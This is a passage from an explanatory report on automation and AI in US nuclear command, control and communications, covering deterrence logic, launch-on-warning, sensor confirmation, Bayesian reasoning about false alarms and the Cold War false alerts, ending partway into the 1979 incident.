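# Automation in nuclear command, control and communications: reliable retaliation and the time to judge a warning

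## What a nuclear command system does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and radio links that a state uses to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. The American system is the best documented, and most of the public evidence on automation concerns it. Machines have done part of the work since the 1950s, and recent advances in artificial intelligence have revived an old question about whether a faster and more automated system makes nuclear war more or less likely.

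The argument that automation makes nuclear war less likely rests on deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing a rival that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or leadership before they can respond. A rival that expects retaliation anyway has little reason to attempt one, so machines that make retaliation more certain should strengthen deterrence. The argument that automation makes nuclear war more likely concerns false warnings. Sensors sometimes report an attack that is not happening, and a leader needs time to find that out. Decision time is the minutes left to judge a warning and choose a response after the technical steps have used up part of the missile's flight time. Automation could lengthen decision time if machines finish those steps sooner and the leader gets the minutes saved,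 or shorten it if everyone involved comes to expect a faster answer.

### The five functions

The Pentagon divides NC3 into five functions, though the wording sometimes varies between its documents. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) takes its list from a 2020 Pentagon handbook. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, whose wording follows the course of an attack more closely.

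Detection, warning and attack characterization come first. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Characterization means working out how many missiles there are, where they came from and what they are aimed at. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a central system that collates the readings, including those from sensors that register nuclear detonations, and assesses whether an attack on North America, US assets or allies is under way. The 2020 handbook defines this function more broadly to include classified intelligence, reports from field commanders and open sources, so a good deal of the information that shapes a nuclear warning comes from outside the missile-warning network.

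Staff officers do most of the planning in peacetime, preparing options for using nuclear weapons and revising them as forces and targets change. The posture review calls this planning "adaptive" because the revising may have to continue during a crisis. In conferencing, the president and senior advisers hear the assessment and discuss the options, usually by voice link from different places. The Pentagon's National Military Command Center is the main hub for these conferences. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, serves as an airborne command center in case an attack destroys the ones on the ground.

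If the president decides to act, the order has to reach the crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines. They receive it as an Emergency Action Message, which can travel by land line, undersea cable, satellite or relay aircraft. The same channels must be able to carry an order to stop. The remaining function, managing the forces, covers their assignment, training, deployment and maintenance, and goes on every day, with or without a crisis.

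Some estimates put the number of separate systems behind these functions at about 250, spread across the military services, commands and Pentagon agencies. Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork that grew program by program over decades, with integration often lagging behind need. The Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and modernization to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. In a crisis, the functions would overlap. Officers would still be refining the assessment while the president was already on the line, and a delay in any function would reduce the few minutes available for all of them.

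### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on command and control, the president may consult military advisers but needs neither their agreement nor that of Congress, and the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. The primer describes this power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* puts more weight on policy tradition and traces the first written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the president.

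Sole authority is partly a safety measure. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, counts it among the reforms meant to keep a rogue commander, or a mistake in a silo or aboard a submarine, from causing a launch. But it also means that others in the system have to reach one person, explain the situation and get an answer before they can launch. That person is also a target. An attack that kills the leaders who can order retaliation, or cuts them off from their forces, is called decapitation, and a large part of NC3 exists to make sure that such an attack would not prevent retaliation.

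### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never without such an order or by accident. American planners call this the always/never requirement. Hays gives the technical terms as positive control for the "always" half and negative control for the "never" half.

A measure that supports "never" can easily weaken "always", and vice versa. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, members of President Kennedy's crisis committee felt at times that they were losing control of the forces. Such worries prompted or sped up measures including the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without authorization. The lock supports "never", but it weakens "always" because the weapon is useless if an attack destroys the means of sending the code. Bombers on airborne alert support "always" because they can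 survive a surprise attack on their bases, but they can also weaken "never". By Hays's account, Air Force generals had authorized nuclear-armed flights near Soviet borders without explicit presidential approval, which risked escalation by military initiative.

In engineering terms, a fail-safe system does nothing when something breaks, while a fail-deadly system guarantees retaliation even after the leadership and its command posts are gone. If a missile crew loses all contact with Washington under fail-safe rules, it waits, perhaps forever, so a rival could prevent it from retaliating by cutting communications. Under fail-deadly rules, the crew may treat the silence as a reason to fire, so a radio failure could start a war.

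US practice calls for two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a warning. This rule, known as dual phenomenology, is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it delays confirmation because the radars detect a missile later in its flight than the satellites do. During the Cold War the United States also made one organization, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), responsible for sensing an attack and another, the Strategic Air Command, responsible for carrying out a response. Hays presents this division as a safeguard against automatic or accidental launch.

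Some improvements don't force such a choice. A radio link that is harder to jam and harder to forge helps real orders get through and keeps false ones out. Much of the hope for machine learning is that it will also help with both halves. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that software could sort through satellite and radar data faster than analysts can and also help them rule out false alarms. If it did both, a leader would have more time and a better warning. It is harder to know whether one piece of software can do both under conditions nobody has ever observed.

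### Retaliating before impact or after it

The value of speed depends on when a state plans to retaliate. Retaliating before impact, commonly called launch on warning, means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. Some writers also call this "launch under attack", while others reserve that phrase for a launch after the first detonations. Retaliating after impact, or riding out the attack, means responding with the forces that survive.

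A state that plans to retaliate before impact has to act on sensor data alone, within a missile's flight time, which is less than half an hour between continents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes that the time for this decision may shrink to minutes, whereas other nuclear decisions could allow days or weeks. If the warning is false, the retaliation is actually a first strike. A state that plans to ride out the attack avoids that mistake, because detonations confirm that the attack is real. However, it needs weapons that can survive the attack, such as submarines at sea, as well as surviving leaders and radio links. The two postures differ most for fixed missile silos, because a silo's location is known and its missile may have to be launched before the incoming warhead arrives.

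The United States keeps its choice ambiguous by maintaining the means to retaliate either before or after impact and not publicly committing to one. An attacker therefore cannot count on finding the missiles still in their silos, which presumably has some deterrent effect. Because both options remain open, automation could help in two different ways. Processing warnings faster matters most for retaliation before impact. Retaliation after impact depends on getting orders through a damaged network, and saving a minute on radar analysis does little to help with that.

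### What "automation" covers

Automation means having a machine do a step that a person used to do. In nuclear command the word covers three different things, and people arguing about "AI and the bomb" often confuse them.

Fixed-rule processing, the oldest form of automation in these systems, follows rules that programmers write in advance, so the same input always produces the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that missile-warning software works largely this way. It applies rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Security planners have preferred such programs because engineers can follow and verify their logic. Predictable software can still give a false warning if its input is wrong. In 1979 a training tape fed into NORAD's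 system produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a failed computer chip produced another.

Machine learning that advises people is newer. The software derives its rules from examples and produces a judgment for a person to use. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a US arms manufacturer, was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi lists other possible uses: matching the infrared signature of a suspected launch against those of known missiles, or spotting odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Both ideas are attractive, and the second addresses the kind of technical fault that has caused false alarms in the past. But learned rules are harder to inspect than written ones, and Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data among the obstacles. There are no real examples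 of a large nuclear attack to train on, because one has never happened.

In automatic execution, the machine takes a step without needing a person's approval. Cortino and Murphy define "autonomous" command and control as a system that will execute operations without human input. The extreme case is a device that launches missiles when its sensor readings meet some condition. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the usual example, though how far it removed people is a separate question. A milder case is a radio relay that forwards a president's order without an operator, which leaves the decision with the president. Judging how dangerous an automated system is therefore requires knowing which step the machine has taken over and what a person can still stop.

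### Seventy years of automated warning

American nuclear warning was partly automated almost from the start. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished the Distant Early Warning Line, fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle that watched for Soviet bombers. Around the same time the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), one of the first computer networks, connected the centers that controlled fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Computers handled the data, but people remained part of the process. Also in 1957 the Soviet Union developed an intercontinental missile, which the Arctic radars could not detect, and the Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), complete by 1961. (Hays writes that BMEWS first looked for bombers, but its name and Cortino and Murphy's chronology suggest that it looked for missiles.) In the 1970s the infrared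 satellites of the Defense Support Program gave the United States a view of launches from space, and together with the radars they formed a comprehensive missile-warning network. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, began deployment in 2011 and will be replaced by a newer series. Agahi describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, still dependent on human operators to interpret the machines' output.

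### How far AI has come by late 2026

Machine learning has so far made more progress in work around NC3 than in NC3 itself. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp (2026), who had examined AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told the magazine War on the Rocks that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its war with Iran. They said nuclear work was continuing, and gave the cybersecurity of NC3 as one area.

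Nuclear planners have given experimental software such as AI limited attention, partly because they have been busy with other work, including replacing aircraft and satellites. A former White House arms control official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that specialists asked why they should take up AI at all when weapons programs were late and over budget and rivals' arsenals were changing.

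Mishra and Reiner, by contrast, see AI integration gaining momentum, and their main evidence is a change in official language. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. In 2025 US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act at the critical steps. In 2026 the command's current head, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's modernization efforts, as Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported. These statements show that the command wants the technology, but they are weak evidence about what it has installed.

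The better-documented examples are on the boundary of nuclear command. NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data was previously kept in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify connections that analysts might miss. A more alarmed article in The New Republic in June 2026 covered the use of AI in "left of launch" work, which aims to stop missiles before they are fired, and called the turn to nuclear capabilities an escalation into untested terrain.

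In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This appears to contradict the account above, but much of the disagreement is about where NC3 ends. AI is already in NC3 if the term includes a sensor-fusion tool at NORAD, but not if it means only the certified path from warning to launch order. Secrecy makes either answer provisional. Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will spread into neighboring systems, and this worries him more than the well-understood danger of giving a machine launch authority. For example, an intelligence summary could reach the president through a chain of analysts, one of whom relied on an AI model several steps earlier, without anyone in the conference knowing.

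## Why a surer and faster response could deter a first strike

A government considering a first strike has to estimate how likely the other side is to retaliate. A faster and more reliable command system could raise that estimate and so deter the attack. This reasoning dates from the 1950s, when American analysts began to distinguish between owning nuclear weapons and being able to retaliate with them.

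### Forces that survive an attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence depended on what a country could still do after an attack, which might be very little. He was disputing the popular view that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war practically impossible. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a rival with ten thousand missiles. But the bombers would first have to survive the rival's attack, and Wohlstetter put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million, even with each bomber in a strong shelter at its own base.

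In Wohlstetter's account, a retaliatory force must meet six requirements. It must run safely in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy its targets. If it fails any one of these, meeting the other five is no use. The third requirement includes both making the decision and communicating it, so command and control has been part of the theory from early on.

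If each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, waiting would be so dangerous that both would have a reason to strike. Neither would need to hurry if both could retaliate even after a first strike. Strategists use the term first-strike stability for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis.

Wohlstetter thought that keeping forces on higher alert discourages a deliberate attack but makes an accidental war more likely. One partial remedy was the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on an uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a further order. Nobody can reliably call back a missile, so he expected leaders to wait for much clearer evidence before launching one, and to be less likely to launch at all. Faster machines can deliver that evidence sooner, but leaders still can't undo a launch.

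### Two routes to retaliation

A state can retaliate before impact or after it, and each route is a chain. Before impact, the warning has to arrive, the leader has to decide in time, and the order has to reach crews who can launch before the warheads land. After impact, some forces have to survive, someone with the authority to use them has to survive, and the order has to get from one to the other. Let B be the chance that the before-impact chain holds and A the chance that the after-impact chain does. Each is the product of its links, so a chain of three links that each work nine times in ten holds only about 73 percent of the time. The attacker escapes retaliation only if both chains break, which makes the overall chance of retaliation

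R = 1 − (1 − B)(1 − A)

Suppose automation raises B from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows the effect for a state with a secure after-impact route and for one with a weak route. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of retaliating after impact | R when B = 0.5 | R when B = 0.8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| A = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

The same technical improvement raises R seven times as much in the second case, because the gain in R equals the gain in B multiplied by (1 − A). Speed therefore matters most to states whose forces or leaders are vulnerable. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly expected the states least sure of their ability to retaliate to find automation most attractive and to accept more risk to get it.

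The formula simplifies by treating the two chains as independent. Both depend on the same president, many of the same command posts and some of the same radio links, so whatever broke the first chain has probably damaged the second. A more exact version would replace A with the chance that the after-impact chain works once the before-impact chain has failed. If that chance is 0.8 instead of 0.9, R falls from 0.95 to 0.90 when B is 0.5.

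R also leaves out the size of the retaliation, though a rival will care whether it faces ten warheads or a thousand. Launching before impact would use silo-based missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy, so a higher B can make retaliation larger as well as more likely. More importantly, R assumes that the attack is real. A system that launched on every alarm would have a high B, but it would eventually start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

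How high R needs to be depends on what the rival expects to happen if it holds back. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks", and Soviet leaders might see great risk in waiting if they were losing a smaller war or expected an American attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a first strike is worth 1 to the attacker if it goes unanswered and −20 if the other side retaliates. In calm times, when waiting is worth 0, even R = 0.1 is enough to deter, because striking has an expected value of −1.1. In a crisis, the attacker may believe that war is coming anyway and value waiting at −15. Striking is then the better choice at R = 0.65, where its expected value is about −12.7, but not at R = 0.86, where it is about −17.1. On this reasoning, a surer response matters most in a severe crisis, which is also when a false alarm would be hardest to dismiss.

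### The claim that time is running out

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, applied this logic to artificial intelligence in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time to respond, which in the terms above means that B is falling. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched ballistic missile about 15. For a hypersonic cruise missile, they quoted a RAND engineer's estimate of perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. They also worried that an enemy might disable the command system before the main attack with stealthy cruise missiles, which can fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar.

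Before turning to AI, they weighed three other responses. One was for the United States to make its second-strike forces more likely to survive an attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of keeping them in silos. That would raise A, but the country would still have to absorb a first strike, with the deaths of many Americans and possibly of its leaders. It would also have to change its modernization plans radically.

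Another option was preemption, or attacking once intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin called this antithetical to American values but perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. It seems the worst of the options for first-strike stability, because a rival that knew of the policy would have a reason to strike even earlier. The United States could also put its rivals in equal danger by placing missiles near their borders or coasts, in the hope that they would then negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin credited this kind of pressure with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but conceded that the approach would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

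Their AI option aims to raise B directly. The president would choose responses in advance, and software would detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces. (Their 2024 sequel, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, would let the president choose between manual control and automatic execution.) The proposal caused an uproar, though they were less committed to it than their title implied. They wrote that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that choosing this option over the others was not their main concern. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He wanted adversaries never to doubt that the United States could command its nuclear forces. The article remains a standard statement of the case. *Out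 of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes it among the arguments for nuclear automation, and treats more accurate early warning as a separate benefit.

The claim about warning time is weaker than it first appears. O'Brien (2019) pointed out in *Whither Skynet?* that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight and so gives leaders more warning. Its maneuvers conceal the target, but the president would still probably know how many weapons were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles launched off the coast endanger Washington, but said this had been true since the Cold War.

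The six-minute figure also applies only if the launcher is close to its target, since a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 330 miles in that time. In such an attack, the main problem may be detecting the missile at all, which software that processes warnings faster would not solve.

### Submarines and the problem of decapitation

Even if the time to respond is shrinking, this may matter little to a country with missile submarines hidden at sea. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) asked Michael Horowitz about Lowther and McGiffin's article. Horowitz replied that a state with secure forces can probably absorb changes in speed because it can always retaliate. In the formula, B hardly matters if A is close to 1. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike means there has already been a first one, but launching sooner wouldn't stop the warheads already in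 flight. A faster launch would have to help by deterring the attack, and secure submarines already provide much of that deterrence.

Submarines are likely to survive a first strike because they are very hard to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained why in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI might help searchers by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time, since a single survivor might carry as many as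 200 warheads.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could end the near-certainty of retaliation. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial precedent. It was fairly good for part of the Cold War, but Winter-Levy noted that it was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

However, surviving submarines are only one link in the after-impact chain. In 1958, when the Polaris missile submarine was still in development, Wohlstetter rated its ability to survive an attack highly but expected severe problems in getting orders to it, because the enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy the communication centers. Suppose the submarines have a 0.99 chance of surviving, someone with authority to order retaliation has a 0.6 chance of surviving, and the order has a 0.8 chance of getting through. These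 invented numbers give A = 0.48, so the country would have roughly an even chance of being able to retaliate even though its submarines were almost invulnerable.

Decapitation is therefore the best answer to the submarine objection, but it isn't clearly an argument for speed. An attack that killed the president in the first few minutes would also break the chain for launching before impact, and software that advises the president faster would then be useless. Automation would help only if it sped up the warning enough for the president to escape or decide, or if it acted without the president.

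Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, drew a tree of the conditions for a successful response. An authorized order to retaliate can come from leaders who survive or from people to whom they have delegated authority beforehand. Britain uses a form of delegation: its submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. O'Brien suggested that the United States could adopt similar letters, add mobile command posts and backup communications, or restore mid-air refueling to the president's aircraft so that it can stay airborne for hours longer. None of these requires a faster judgment about a warning. Delegation does increase the risk on the "never" side, since more people can then launch. Davis, a former Pentagon official, would ban it except under high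 alert.

Some evidence also suggests that decapitation was never likely to succeed against the United States. According to Davis, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the command system would ensure massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike, although the response might be less coherent if American forces were not fully alert. An attacker today would face deeply buried bunkers, airborne command posts and duplicate networks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyberattacks were the most plausible way for AI to change this, but an attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without appearing to begin a first strike. These uncertainties should make an attacker cautious, but Wohlstetter warned against relying on them too heavily, because the attacker chooses the time and circumstances and may know much more about its own plan than the defender does.

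A defender's doubts about its own command system can also be dangerous. Davis recalls the worry that, in an extreme crisis, military advisers would tell the president that no one could be certain the system would survive, so the United States would have to launch as soon as an attack began, or even strike first. More reliable communications could weaken the case for that advice. A president who trusts the after-impact route has less reason to use the before-impact one, so raising A may give the president more time to decide than raising B would.

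The submarine objection is also weaker for some other countries. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) judged that China's missile submarines were noisier and easier to find. Some suspected that China was expanding its arsenal because it worried that its forces might not survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials feared missing a real attack more than believing a false warning, while American officials had the opposite priority. A state in China's position would gain more from a faster response, but might also be more willing to act on a doubtful warning.

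### What the rival has to believe

These effects depend on the rival's estimate of R, so an improvement the rival doesn't know about won't deter it, and one it wrongly believes in might deter it very well. Lowther and McGiffin base their own case on the adversary's perception that it cannot prevent retaliation. For automation to reassure, the rival has to know of the improvement, believe that it works and not see it as preparation for an attack.

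The Soviet Union did not meet the first of these conditions with Perimeter, its semi-automatic retaliation system, because it kept the system secret from the Americans. Horowitz and colleagues report that, according to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was assured. A secret system can serve that purpose, though it can't deter or reassure the other side.

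It is harder to convince a rival about software than about most weapons. A rival can watch a missile test or see that a submarine has left port, but it can't see how a program would behave in a war. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can force the other to swerve. A state that automates its response but can't prove it is like a driver who removes the wheel without the other driver seeing. It gives up its own flexibility without making the rival back down. Publishing the code might be more convincing, but it could also show the rival how to defeat the system.

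A rival may also believe in the improvement but mistake it for preparation for a first strike. Wohlstetter gave the example of American missiles based close to the Soviet Union, which were too exposed to survive an attack but well placed to launch one. They would suggest an intention to strike first, and so would tend to provoke war rather than deter it. Faster launch procedures are similarly ambiguous because they are useful both for striking first and for retaliating. In the earlier crisis example, raising R to 0.86 was enough to deter an attacker who put the cost of waiting at 15. If the improvement frightens the attacker into putting that cost at 18, striking becomes the better choice again, at about −17.1 compared with −18 for waiting.

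Some uses of AI meet these conditions better than others. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) judge that AI for reliable communication and decision support is relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilizing, while automated retaliatory launch is highly risky. In communications, software could detect intrusions in the network and reroute messages around damaged parts. An attacker would then be less confident that hacking or bombing the network could prevent retaliation, and the defender would have less reason to escalate quickly after losing part of it. This mainly helps a state retaliate after it has been hit, and does little for a state that plans to strike first with its own network intact. Hruby and Miller still caution that perceptions matter as much as the facts, and that the technology could be destabilizing if only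 one side had it.

### Comparing automation with the alternatives

The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop in February 2025 with 30 participants from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. Its report concluded that the main assumptions behind bringing AI into nuclear command, including its benefits for decision time and stability, had not been tested against alternatives that might achieve similar results with less risk. Participants knew of no agreed American method for comparing an AI proposal with a simpler technical upgrade or a change in doctrine. The meeting was unclassified and lasted one day, so such comparisons may exist in secret. But people who argue publicly for automation usually compare it with leaving the system as it is, which makes almost any improvement look worthwhile.

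A change in doctrine could give leaders much more time to decide than software could. Even an excellent warning program could save only some of the minutes in a missile's flight. Davis proposes planning on the assumption that the response to a surprise nuclear attack could wait many hours, and keeping launch before impact only as an option for extreme alert. The United States might then lose many of its silo-based missiles. Whether this approach is better than automation depends largely on how much those missiles add to deterrence when the submarines are already at sea.

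Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also doubted that automation would necessarily give leaders more time. Quick analysis could encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict, leaving a president less time to think.

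## Turning sensor signals into a warning of attack

Before a leader can decide how to respond, computers and officers have to determine whether the heat detected by satellites and the echoes picked up by radars mean the country is under attack. Machines can do much of this faster than people, but speed alone doesn't prevent false alarms.

### From a launch to a confidence level

After investigating a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave a detailed public account of the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Much of the equipment is newer now, but the basic order of the steps in the warning process seems to be the same.

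An infrared satellite first detects the heat of a missile's motor. In the system the senators described, computers compared this heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so engineers must set the filter to catch every launch without sending operators too many irrelevant reports. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the modern version, in which software raises an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, for example by showing a strong heat source or a ballistic trajectory.

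Ground radars then track the missile itself. Coastal radars should detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars should detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later.

When the data suggest a threat or are ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts, including NORAD's, join a call named a Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and begins measures to help the forces survive. A Missile Attack Conference adds the president. From January 1979 through June 1980 there were 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences and another 147, about eight a month, in which people had to judge possible threats to North America. There were only four Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conferences in that period.

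NORAD also states how confident it is that an attack is under way. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) says that NORAD normally reports high confidence only if more than one radar system confirms the first detection, and that only a high-confidence report leads to a conference with the president.

### What a second kind of sensor can rule out

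Dual phenomenology protects against anything that fools only one of the two kinds of sensor. In 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. An infrared satellite would have detected no rocket plumes, but the United States had no such warning satellites yet. A natural heat source, by contrast, may look like a rocket motor to a satellite but gives a radar nothing to track.

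Two sensors of the same kind offer less protection than two of different kinds. An essay from the Nautilus Institute examines US Strategic Command's procedures, which also rely on "stereo" coverage by two satellites that view the same heat source from different positions. This helps locate a launch, but an unusual heat source could mislead both satellites.

A satellite and a radar can together establish that missiles have been launched, but officers must also work out where the missiles are going, and they may get this wrong. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included the launch of four missiles. According to a declassified memo from the National Security Archive, the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when tracking showed that the missiles would come down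 in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

A second sensor may also report too late. In October 1979, a radar on the Pacific coast reported a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine near Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, took the Pentagon's call at 4 a.m. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

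Finally, two good sensors can't prevent an error introduced after they take their readings. Computers combine the readings, format the messages and send them to other command posts, and a fault there can produce a warning of an attack that no sensor has detected. The best-known American false alarms happened this way.

### What an alarm is worth

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor may produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule shows how far an alarm should change the estimated chance of an attack:

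odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a satellite system detects 99.9 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000. In ten million days there would be about 100 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that a given alarm is real is only about 9 percent.

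Suppose a radar system would also detect 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Its errors are unrelated to the satellite's. If the radar also reports an attack, its report multiplies the odds of attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, and the chance of attack rises to about 99 percent.

That confidence depends on the two systems' errors being unrelated. Suppose that 5 percent of the satellite's false alarms come with a false alarm from the radar, perhaps because both sets of data pass through the same faulty computer. The radar's report then multiplies the odds of attack by only about 20, and the chance that a double alarm signals a real attack is about 66 percent.

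| What the sensors report | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only, before the radar could confirm it | 9% |
| Both alarm, with unrelated errors | 99% |
| Both alarm, with 5% of satellite false alarms shared | 66% |
| Both alarm, with all satellite false alarms shared | 9% |
| Satellite alarm, but the radar finds nothing when it should | 0.1% |

Getting the satellite alarm a minute sooner would not change these figures. Cutting the satellite's false alarms tenfold would raise the probability that its alarm is real from 9 to 50 percent, but adding the less accurate radar would raise it much further if the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's. Independence matters more than speed for deciding whether an attack is real, and speed is most useful when it leaves time for the second sensor to report.

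Combining the sensors in one machine-learning model can destroy this independence. A flaw in the model's learned rules can distort its reading of both sensors. The model might also learn that a radar track usually follows a satellite detection, and start to accept a faint echo as confirmation because the satellite has already raised an alarm. A false alarm from the satellite would then make a false confirmation from the radar more likely. An officer who saw only the model's combined score couldn't tell that this had happened, but separate displays for each sensor would at least show when they disagreed.

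The real record was worse than the example. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If the daily chance of attack was again 1 in 100,000, the chance that an attack was under way at any one of those conferences was only about 1 in 700.

If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the satellite alarm alone implies about a 91 percent chance that an attack is under way. NORAD's Cold War procedures made a similar adjustment. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two could justify high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one faulty sensor could be enough to justify that confidence. In a crisis, NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as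 a sign of attack.

An alarm is more believable when war is likely, but the initial estimate of that likelihood comes from people under great strain and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Intelligence about a rival's intentions also can't show that a computer has failed.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack for testing NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the live warning display. The Archive calls the usual story, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

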